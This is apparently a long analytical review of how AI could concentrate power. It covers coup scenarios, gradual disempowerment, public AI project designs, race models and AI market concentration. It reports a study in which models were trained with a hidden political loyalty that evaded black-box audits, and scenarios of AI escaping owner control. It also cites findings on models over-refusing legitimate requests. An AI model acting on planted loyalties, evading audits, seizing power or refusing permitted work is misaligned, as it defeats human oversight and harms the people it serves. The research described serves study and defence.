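A company head could take power by selling the army AI systems secretly loyal to him or her, or by building a private army. The sale works only if the army widely deploys fully autonomous weapons and no auditor can detect the loyalty. In the report's private-army scenario, a company automates its own research, replaces all its employees, earns trillions of dollars and builds a huge industry of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of tiny drones to neutralise key officials. This scenario requires a long technical lead, factories that run without people, and a government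 that lets the whole industry grow before it acts, all of which are large assumptions.

A head of state can rely on authority that already exists. If autonomous forces answer to the president alone, the president can order them to act. Even without such forces, a president with sole use of the best AI could plan election campaigns, watch opponents, and prosecute them under laws the government currently lacks the staff to enforce. AI could also replace the people who work in the bodies meant to restrain a president, such as an electoral commission. This slower route depends on the legislature, courts and opposition parties having no comparable AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that a successful American state project to build superintelligence could create that situation, leaving democracy dependent on the goodwill and competence of the few people in control.

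Officers own no AI company and have less legal authority than a president, but they are close to the weapons. In one of the report's scenarios, most of the military takes advice from the same AI system. A few officers with access to the best hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The soldiers are still human, so the plan works only if they believe the AI. In another scenario, a president hacks the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that such an attack would be attractive because it can give the attacker control of an automated army's weapons, whereas a bomb would destroy them.

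No route requires an army made up entirely of machines. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders could keep other forces from intervening. The head of state's routes seem to depend least on untried technology, since leaders have removed checks on their own power many times without AI. The report's warning therefore applies to governments as much as to companies.

### Losing influence without a coup

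Most people could also lose their influence without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought, so they eventually break down if they neglect people too badly. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want.

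Competition drives the process because a company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets faster AI systems decide. Young people have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, which makes employers rely on AI sooner. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing public opinion and the governments that might otherwise step in. A state that collects its taxes from AI profits also has less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

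In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the owners of AI would end up in charge, because power may pass to the AI systems themselves if the work is too fast and complicated for people to supervise. They argue that training each system to do what its designers intend would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

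In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect much the same loss of influence but focus on the incentives of the powerful. The title refers to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals often do less for ordinary citizens than governments that live off taxes, because they do not depend on a productive population. A state or company that got most of its income from AI would have a similar reason to neglect people. Drago and Laine expect the change to start inside companies, which would stop hiring juniors and then lay off people at higher and higher levels, a process they call pyramid replacement. Davidson and colleagues add that citizens whom the state no longer needs as taxpayers would be less able to resist a coup.

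Oil is an imperfect comparison. An oil field keeps producing for decades, while a leading AI model can fall behind within months, so its owner has to keep investing. Institutions also matter. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which offers some hope for democracies that receive large AI revenues, provided their institutions are already sound. But AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because a ruler with oil money still has to find people to serve in the army and bureaucracy, while AI could supply both the money and the labour. In the example above, it could produce the $20 billion and also reduce the number of supporters the ruler has to pay.

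*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of a gradual loss of power take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that people could lose power through gradual dependence but deny that delegation alone would make the loss permanent. People who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to take them back, and may have other systems to turn to. A complete argument has to explain why both would fail. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under an AI-dominated economy as a tail risk (unlikely but very bad) and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

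### Searching for a planted loyalty

Most of these scenarios cannot yet be tested by experiment, but researchers can plant a crude secret loyalty in an existing model and see whether anyone finds it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to favour a particular politician. Under certain conditions, the models encouraged users to take extreme actions that would help the politician. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations meant not to.

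Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect it by questioning the models and reading the replies, as an outside auditor might. They varied how much the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | How often the standard techniques exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| The model might have a hidden objective | Never |
| The objective might be a secret loyalty | Never |
| Also the conditions that activate it | Never |
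| The politician's name, but not the conditions | At most 17% of attempts with any technique |

An automated auditor, which held whole conversations with the models, did no better at the first three levels. When it was given all the information, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three loyal models. Even this result is unclear, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any of the special training.

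Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor that read samples of the data could pick out planted examples even when they were only about 3% of the total, though it made more mistakes when the examples were rarer. Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that examine a model's internal workings, but they cite an earlier experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which such methods could recover a hidden objective that direct questioning never revealed.

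The models were small, and the loyalty was far simpler than a plan to take over an army. A more elaborate loyalty might be harder to hide, and future auditors will have better tools. Still, the results suggest that an auditor needs the training data and the model's internals, which a company's leaders can refuse to provide. Davidson and colleagues think those leaders are the most likely to plant a secret loyalty. They recommend giving independent auditors the data, the code and records of every change to it, and having separate human teams control different stages of development. They also suggest storing a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several safe places, which would expose later tampering but not a loyalty planted during training.

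### Rules against helping with power grabs

Davidson and colleagues also want developers to include a rule against assisting coups in the documents that describe how AI models should behave. Anthropic's constitution, the document that instructs Claude, now contains such a rule. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that it tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, gather power illegitimately. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The aim is to restore some of the resistance that is lost when machines replace people.

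However, the rule covers only Anthropic's general-access models. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* reports that Anthropic told *Time* magazine that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The comparison with a soldier may therefore not apply to the models soldiers use, whose obedience a coup would most need. A company can also rewrite its rules or train a version of the model without them.

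*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 public models, half American and half Chinese, comply with requests to gain power or remove it from others. The requests ranged from personal rivalries to the control of whole societies and did not specify a method. Models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to make someone else lose power, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone for oneself. In that last group, refusals rose from 13.8% when the target was one person to 41.3% when it was a society.

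The models therefore drew roughly the right distinction, but they still gave some help with nearly six in ten requests to take power from a society. PowerBench measures refusal, not whether a request is legitimate, so this figure needs careful interpretation. Winning a licence that a competitor holds also takes power from someone, and a model should often help with that. The differences between models are more worrying for anyone relying on developers' rules. Average refusal of requests about power ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% across models, so a user refused by one model could try another. The odds of refusal were about twice as high when the request came from an AI agent. That might slow a leader who acts through many AI agents, provided the agents are honest about being AIs.

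Teaching models to obey the law, which the coup report also recommends, creates a different problem. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested how models respond to requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. Models from seven families refused 75% of the time, even when they recognised what was wrong with the rule. Such a model might refuse to help a general overthrow an elected government but, if the coup succeeded anyway, also refuse to help citizens evade his decrees. It would be less of an obstacle to a ruler who changes the law before breaking with democracy than to one who takes power by military force.

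### How likely experts think it is

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons, read one another's anonymous answers, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts compared 24 risks for 2025 to 2030. They gave power centralisation an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the 3.49 shared by the three highest-rated risks.

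The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from power centralisation at 18.0% on average (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if companies and governments carried on as before. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, their estimate fell to 11%. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

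These figures cover more than the chance of a coup. The survey's definition of power centralisation also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of authoritarian lock-in. An expert who expected AI to cost poorer countries $100 billion could have given the same answer as one who expected a dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. The survey is better evidence that specialists rank the problem near the top than that its probability is 18%.

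The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to the risks. They mostly gave the main responsibility for prevention to public authorities and developers of general-purpose AI. For power centralisation, that leaves prevention largely to the organisations that might gain the power.

### Factories, rivals and courts

Until robots can do all the mining, manufacturing and transport that a robot army requires, many people could notice a plot and refuse to help. This is a serious objection to the private army, which has to grow from nothing without alarming the state. Davidson and colleagues answer that a company could legally build an industry of civilian robots first and convert it later, but such an industry would be conspicuous long before it was dangerous. The objection is weaker against a president or officer who takes over robots the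 state has already paid for. Even then, an army cannot automate its fighting units overnight, so their automation is something to watch for signs of trouble.

Rival AI systems are another obstacle. If several developers are about equally advanced, their systems can inspect one another's work, and an army can buy from more than one of them. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues oppose merging developers into a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and they want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest systems. But having several suppliers gives little protection if they all used one developer's AI to design their products, because every robot could then have the same secret loyalty. Rivalry between companies also does little to restrain a government that can give orders to all of them.

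Courts, legislatures and elections have survived many ambitious leaders, and *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* argues that AI might guard against democratic decline as easily as speed it up. Davidson and colleagues think that modest safeguards could prevent many attempts to seize power, because most people who might try would do so only if they had an easy opportunity. They also expect other powerful people to defend safeguards that protect their own position. But institutions depend on people to act. When a court rules against a president, officials have to carry out the ruling, and police may have to enforce it. If machines that obey the president have replaced both, the ruling may have no effect. Institutions are therefore most useful before the executive automates its staff, while they can still set conditions on how it does so.

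### Would the owner really be in control?

Some researchers think a superintelligence would not give its owner power, because nobody could control it and whoever built it would soon lose power to it. Speed is part of the reason. Davidson and colleagues think advanced AI might do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. An owner who checked on such a system every morning could be like a board that meets once a year to supervise a chief executive much cleverer than any of the directors. The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI already had trouble supervising far weaker systems.

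If this view is right, the division of votes and shares at a company like Larch would matter little once the system was running. It would still matter beforehand, because the people with the votes can decide whether to build the system and how long to test it. A coup would also still be possible. Davidson and colleagues note that people are less likely to attempt one with AI that is obviously unreliable. But a leader might be tempted to try with a system that only appeared obedient, and the coup might succeed for a while before the AI took power itself. By then, the leader would have removed the courts, officers and officials who might have noticed the danger and switched the system off.

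## 2025: competing designs for a public or international AI project

Governments could respond to the danger of a privately owned superintelligence by building the system themselves or by merging companies' efforts under public control. OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested something similar in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), where they wrote that major governments could set up a project "that many current efforts become part of". They wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but admitted that they did not yet know how to design it.

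Most designs for such a project copy an older organisation. The usual models are the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb; CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run together; and Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a global network of communications satellites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, online July 2025) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes leaving the work to regulated companies and opening their shares to investors everywhere.

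The table compares the five designs. Where a proposal for AI leaves a point open, the answer follows the original organisation.

| Design | Who pays | Who votes | Who holds the weights | Who may use the results | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | Nobody outside that government | The government | Anyone the government allows | Short in an emergency, longer if companies resist in court |
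| "CERN for AI" | Member governments | Member governments, one vote each | A joint laboratory | Members, perhaps everyone | Probably years, for a treaty |
| "Intelsat for AI" | Member states, as shareholders | Members, largely in proportion to investment and use | The treaty organisation | Paying customers | Probably years, for a treaty |
| Allied partnership | The US, its allies and companies | In practice the US, after consulting the others | A data centre in the US, perhaps also licensed bodies abroad | Users in member countries, with the US first | A pilot, then a new stage every year or two |
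| Open Global Investment | Private investors and public funds | Shareholders, some with many votes per share | The companies | Customers, within government rules | Can start at once |

### Secrecy, votes and civilian control in the originals

Belfield recounts that the American government paid for the atomic bomb partly through a secret account hidden from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the project. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it after Roosevelt's death made him president, and within four months he used the bomb on Japan without public debate. The secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union, which had several spies inside the project. Perhaps the most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist.

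Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists but had no part in its decisions, and the United States denied them the bomb after the war. An army general, Leslie Groves, ran the project. Congress voted to put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, when the bomb already existed. With superintelligence, waiting until it exists to establish civilian control might be too late, since a government that no longer needs soldiers or officials has less reason to obey a new law.

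CERN exists because particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Its members funded larger machines one at a time, which let them build trust before committing more money. AI training has a similar cost problem, but CERN can admit scientists from rival states and share its results because its physics has little military use. An AI laboratory would have to stop visiting staff, some of whom Bostrom points out might have diplomatic protection, from stealing the model's weights. CERN's record as a civilian body is therefore weak evidence about a project whose results would have military value.

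Intelsat was closer to a business. Its members were shareholders who earned a return and voted in proportion to their investment and their use of the system. To protect smaller members, a second chamber gave each country one vote, and some decisions needed a supermajority. The United States dominated Intelsat at first, and other countries gradually gained power. Intelsat never had a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival, Intersputnik, and several countries launched their own satellites. Intelsat was later privatized, and its shares were publicly traded from 2013 to 2020.

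A dominant country can accept weighted voting and give up some control over time. But the United States needed partners for a satellite network, because an international call requires a ground station at both ends. A country that already had a superintelligence might not need partners.

### A partnership led by the United States

The partnership is one of four institutions in Belfield's paper, along with domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement to restrict exports of advanced chips. He argues that if costs keep rising, only the richest companies and states will be able to train frontier models. On the trend he describes, a training run in 2030 might use ten thousand times as much computation as GPT-4, in a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people uses. Building up to that scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

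This part of his case looks weaker than it did in 2024, since OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in one round in March 2026. His other reason for including allies, that they have resources the project would need, has held up better. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, Canada and France have plentiful electricity, and Britain and Canada have researchers.

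The partnership would grow in five phases. Governments would agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance. They would then build a cluster, train a frontier model and give members access to it. If that worked, they would pay for a larger cluster every year or two. In the fourth phase the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects in its member countries. Chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else, but governments would not ban the other projects. Finally, the partnership could share evidence with adversaries such as China, or even admit inspectors, to show that it was not preparing an attack.

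Members might access the models in the central data centre over the internet. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt them and serve local users. Belfield compares this with a plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection.

He considers several voting rules, including unanimity, one vote per country, and votes that partly reflect each country's contribution. All of them risk deadlock or letting other countries outvote the United States, so he expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting the others. Allies could set conditions before they joined, complain afterwards and, as a last resort, leave. He prefers the F-35 fighter program as a precedent. Allies shared its costs and received access according to their contributions, but the program is also notorious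 for delays and overspending.

An ally's leverage from threatening to leave would depend on the timing. The data centres would be in the United States, guarded by its security services, so an ally that left could not take the weights with it. Taiwan and the Netherlands would keep some leverage for as long as new clusters needed Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines. But Taiwan, like Japan and South Korea, relies on the United States for its defence. Allies that contribute early may not receive a share later, as Britain found after 1945.

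Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. In his judgment, the allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, resistance to misuse, peacefulness and avoiding a hostile race. It comes second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. The best reason for its high rankings is that several governments would have to discuss each large training run, so one leader could hardly start one in secret. That protection would weaken if the United States began sharing little information with its partners.

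### Open Global Investment

Bostrom builds on the present arrangement, in which investor-owned private companies lead. In his most detailed example, a single listed American company, "AGI Corp", sells shares around the world. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival powers, may buy up to perhaps 20% per country. Ideally, charities that act for all of humanity would also hold a significant stake. The US government could subsidise AGI Corp, restrict its competitors' access to chips and allow it to buy those competitors. Bostrom also describes a version with several companies, which is closer to the current situation, and does not favour either version.

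The government could still block a dangerous product, or stop development until the company met safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. To make these promises harder to break, Bostrom suggests that the company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad, and that foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys to its American data centres. With nine such governments, the data centres might run as long as four kept sending approval, so six would have to withhold it to shut them down.

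One of the plan's main attractions is speed, because company law and stock exchanges already exist, while a treaty might take years or decades. The plan also benefits people who could obstruct it. Founders keep their companies, and politicians and wealthy investors who own shares have a reason to oppose a seizure of the company. A rival state that owned part of AGI Corp would gain from its success and might race against it less desperately. Bostrom claims only a marginal effect, because rivals would still fear that the United States would keep the best systems for itself. He also thinks power would be less concentrated than in a national project, since the company and the government could each refuse to go ahead.

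Bostrom's argument about fairness uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's people. If they all had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

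The result reverses when measured by how much the top 1% of owners would hold. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, so they would own about half of AGI Corp if its shares were distributed in proportion to wealth. In the equal American project, no 1% of the world's people could hold more than about 24%, because Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. Bostrom's plan spreads ownership across more countries but lets the very rich own more of the total. The poorest half of humanity would own next to nothing under either plan.

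Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that the realistic alternatives would give them even less. He adds that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf. These buyers would have to pay the market price, which for 1% of OpenAI would be billions of dollars.

The founders and early investors paid far less for their shares, or received them for their work. Anyone who thinks they have endangered the world by racing to build AGI will object to a plan that secures their fortunes. Taxes could recover some of the money, but the promise against punitive taxation limits how much. Most of the company's tax would go to the United States, which is one reason Bostrom thinks other countries might prefer a project modelled on Intelsat.

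Votes are a bigger problem, because the whole world could share in the profits while a few people chose the board. To show how a company could separate votes from profits, Bostrom gives three classes of share with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a founder held 0.1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founder would have half the votes. With 1% of the shares, it would be 91%. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrations and would like votes to be widely distributed, but he also suggests giving the top class to founders and other "key parties". Politicians who owned shares might also be slow to regulate the company, for the same reason they would defend it from seizure.

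### The case for fewer projects

The allied partnership and the single-company version of Open Global Investment would both reduce the number of frontier AI projects. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave a mathematical argument for having fewer projects.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

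Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

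If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. Its safety level can be as high as Δ/*e*. If it took more precautions, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. When *e* is 1, the risk of disaster is 10% with a lead of 0.9 and 70% with a lead of 0.3.

The next table gives the formulas' results for fully hostile teams (*e* = 1). Recklessness can make up for a large gap in skill when *μ* is 2, but skill matters much more when *μ* is 10.

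| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *μ* = 2 | Two teams, *μ* = 10 | Five teams, *μ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Merging five teams into two usually lowers the risk, sometimes by a lot. It doesn't when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats four others. The race tends to be more dangerous when teams know more, which is a reason against having developers publish their progress.

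Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to change the number of teams was usually to encourage them to merge. A single team has no rivals, so it can take every precaution. But the model counts any AI that works as a success, whatever its owner does with it, and leaves out everyone outside the teams. It therefore covers the danger of an AI that nobody can control, but not that of an obedient AI with a bad owner.

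### The case for several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's best guess is that merging the Western projects would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though they are very unsure. They also wrote the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with a third author.

They doubt that a merger would do much to slow the race. Teams inside one project can still compete, and governments could regulate several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have a reason to examine rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

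If the West pooled its chips, it might gain a longer lead over China and could use the extra time to test its systems. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the model weights, or blockading Taiwan. A government that had promoted the project to voters as the way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

This objection can be put in terms of the race model, because a merger that reduces the number of teams (*n*) may raise the enmity between them (*e*). If *μ* is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, five teams with an enmity of 0.2 take every precaution and face no risk of disaster, while two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 50% risk. Five companies under common rules could therefore be safer than two superpowers that hate each other.

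A single project would also have no rivals to expose a secret loyalty in its models. No competitor would push it to sell its best systems, so everybody else would probably have weaker AI. It would work more closely with the government than each of several companies could, since one president would have to deal with all of them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, similar to Bostrom's singleton.

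It is unclear whether a single AI project would be more secure than several. One project is easier to guard than five and could get more help from the government. But it would also be a more valuable target, and a very large project has more staff and buildings for spies to infiltrate.

Good rules might limit a single project's power. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and restricting the project's freedom to lobby or buy media companies. But the project might ignore these rules once it was powerful enough, whereas a company can't get rid of its competitors just by deciding to.

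Belfield concedes that his partnership would concentrate power, taking the frontier "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He answers that rising costs have already left very few companies in the race, and he asks for strong oversight by Congress and the courts. Costs have indeed narrowed the field, but going from four projects to one would still leave a worried engineer with no competitor to work for. The engineer would have to depend on the overseers, and Congress barely knew about the Manhattan Project during the war.

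Whether to merge AI developers into a single project depends heavily on whether governments can regulate several developers at once. If they can, they can slow the race without creating a monopoly, and the case for merging is much weaker. If they can't, a merger might still prevent a disaster, but a government too weak to restrain four companies would also have trouble restraining the merged one. Outright government ownership would avoid that problem, but someone would then need to restrain the government.

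### What governments had taken up by October 2026

No government or international organisation is publicly known to have adopted any of the four designs for a public or shared frontier project. In June 2025, Bostrom knew of no frontier AGI project under government or international control, and in October 2026 Chesterman found that private companies were still making many of the key decisions. A government could run a national project in secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city would be hard to hide.

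The closest thing to a CERN for AI in these accounts is a European Commission plan, reported in 2024, to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which Belfield described as a proposal under consideration. The United States, Japan, Australia and the European Union have public supercomputing programmes, but these serve researchers and are not a joint effort to build AGI.

When governments discussed AI at the United Nations in 2024, Chesterman found "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution. The UN estimated in the same year that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that a hundred had joined none. He thinks major international institutions usually need a crisis before they are created, as the International Atomic Energy Agency was after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers were still debating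 the basics in January 2026, when Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) asked whether to have such a project at all.

Open Global Investment needs no founding treaty, and Bostrom sees the present situation as a rough version of it. People in many countries can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, although the companies' founders control the votes. In mid-2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still private, so most people could invest in them only through listed companies that owned a stake. Selling shares to the public would bring those three closer to his model. Governments would also have to promise not to seize the companies or force out foreign shareholders.

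## 2025 and 2026: whether the market leaves AI in few hands

No government is known to have taken over frontier AI development, so competition between companies largely determines how many organisations can build the strongest models. Some economists expect very few to survive because they think frontier AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more. Water supply is the usual example, because a second set of pipes under every street would cost a lot and add little.

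### The cost of a second company

Training a model costs a large sum, *F*, however many people use it. Answering each request costs a small amount, *c*, so a company that answers *q* requests spends *F* + *cq*. Two companies that split the same requests spend 2*F* + *cq* between them.

Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) gives rough figures for OpenAI: perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5, about $5 billion to run its models, and expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. The table keeps the running cost at $5 billion and varies the training cost.

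| Training cost (*F*) | One company | Two companies | Extra cost of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5.1 billion | $5.2 billion | 2% |
| $1 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | 17% |
| $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | 67% |

On this formula, one company is always cheaper than several, so the comparison between the training cost, *F*, and what customers will pay matters more. If customers pay $13 billion, $8 billion remains after running costs. That would cover training for eight companies at $1 billion each, but it wouldn't cover even one company at $10 billion. If the market were ten times larger, eight companies could each afford to train a $10 billion model.

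Training costs have risen quickly. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the cost of a frontier training run at about $100 million in April 2024, said models then in development would cost about $1 billion, and projected $5 billion to $10 billion for 2025 and 2026.

A price war makes it harder to recover these sums. If two models are equally good, each company gains customers by undercutting the other, until the price is close to *c* and neither recovers *F*. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported that many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Customers benefit while investors accept the losses. When investors stop, weaker companies leave the market, and the survivors can raise prices.

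User data could also favour the leader, if more users provide more training data and the better models that result attract more users. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect among business customers. A company that builds a product on one model learns to adapt that model cheaply, which gives it a reason to stay. The effect weakens if the company can apply what it has learned to a rival's model.

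Chip shortages favor buyers who can order years ahead. AI that speeds up its own development could do the most to concentrate the market, because the leader would then use its own model, which would be better at research than any alternative, to extend its lead.

### Whether second best is good enough

Goldstein and Salib reply that a competitor doesn't have to pay what the leader paid. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics pointed out that DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of earlier research, but so does OpenAI's.

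They give two reasons to expect more of this. First, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability every eight months. Second, ability rises slowly with computing power. If doubling a model's performance takes a thousand times as much compute, a competitor with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach 79% of its performance.

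The halving rate alone doesn't support their claim that matching the best model six months later is cheap. If costs halve every eight months, the same model would still cost 59% of the original price after six months (2^(−6/8)) and an eighth after two years. To stay only six months behind while spending far less, a competitor must accept a somewhat weaker model or find savings of its own, as DeepSeek seems to have done.

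Goldstein and Salib have the stronger argument about user data for now. Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on good problems and simulated environments than on millions of users. Products also differ. Some people prefer Claude for its manner or ChatGPT for its mathematics, and may pay for both.

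Events have supported the optimists so far. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. GPT-4 was well ahead at the time. Fourteen months later, they counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Vipra and Korinek called the competition fierce but still expected economies of scale to concentrate the market.

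The two sides differ mainly on whether a model slightly behind the best will remain a good substitute for it. It probably will for summarising documents, but the second-best system may be worth much less in a cyberattack or a race to invent a drug. The answer also depends on how fast AI improves. On Bostrom's formula, a six-month lead is worth far more when ability doubles every month than when it doubles every year. Goldstein and Salib's case is therefore weakest in the situation that worries people most, when AI does most of the work of improving AI.

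### How concentrated the market is

The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) has some of the best recent counts of AI developers. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models rose from 9 to 47. Over about three years, the number at the "AI Economic Frontier" rose from 2 to 8. A developer is on this frontier if it offers the best quality available at some price, so one with a cheap, weaker model can qualify. The count of eight therefore overstates how many companies could build the single strongest system. Goldstein and Salib put that number at roughly four: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI.

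All four have had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the past few years. On one popular leaderboard, where users compare two models' answers, OpenAI lost first place to Anthropic in March 2024 and to Google that August, and regained it both times. By November 2024, the first-placed model had an expected win rate of only 57.7% against the fourth-placed one. In early September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at the top of an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and by the end of the month Anthropic was ahead. OECD economists found that models typically stay on the price and quality frontier for only a few months.

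Revenue has also become less concentrated. OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI in 2023, and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, received another 30%. The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026). *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) later put OpenAI level or slightly ahead. The Reuters and Axios figures come from unnamed sources, so the order is uncertain, but neither company dominates as OpenAI did in 2023.

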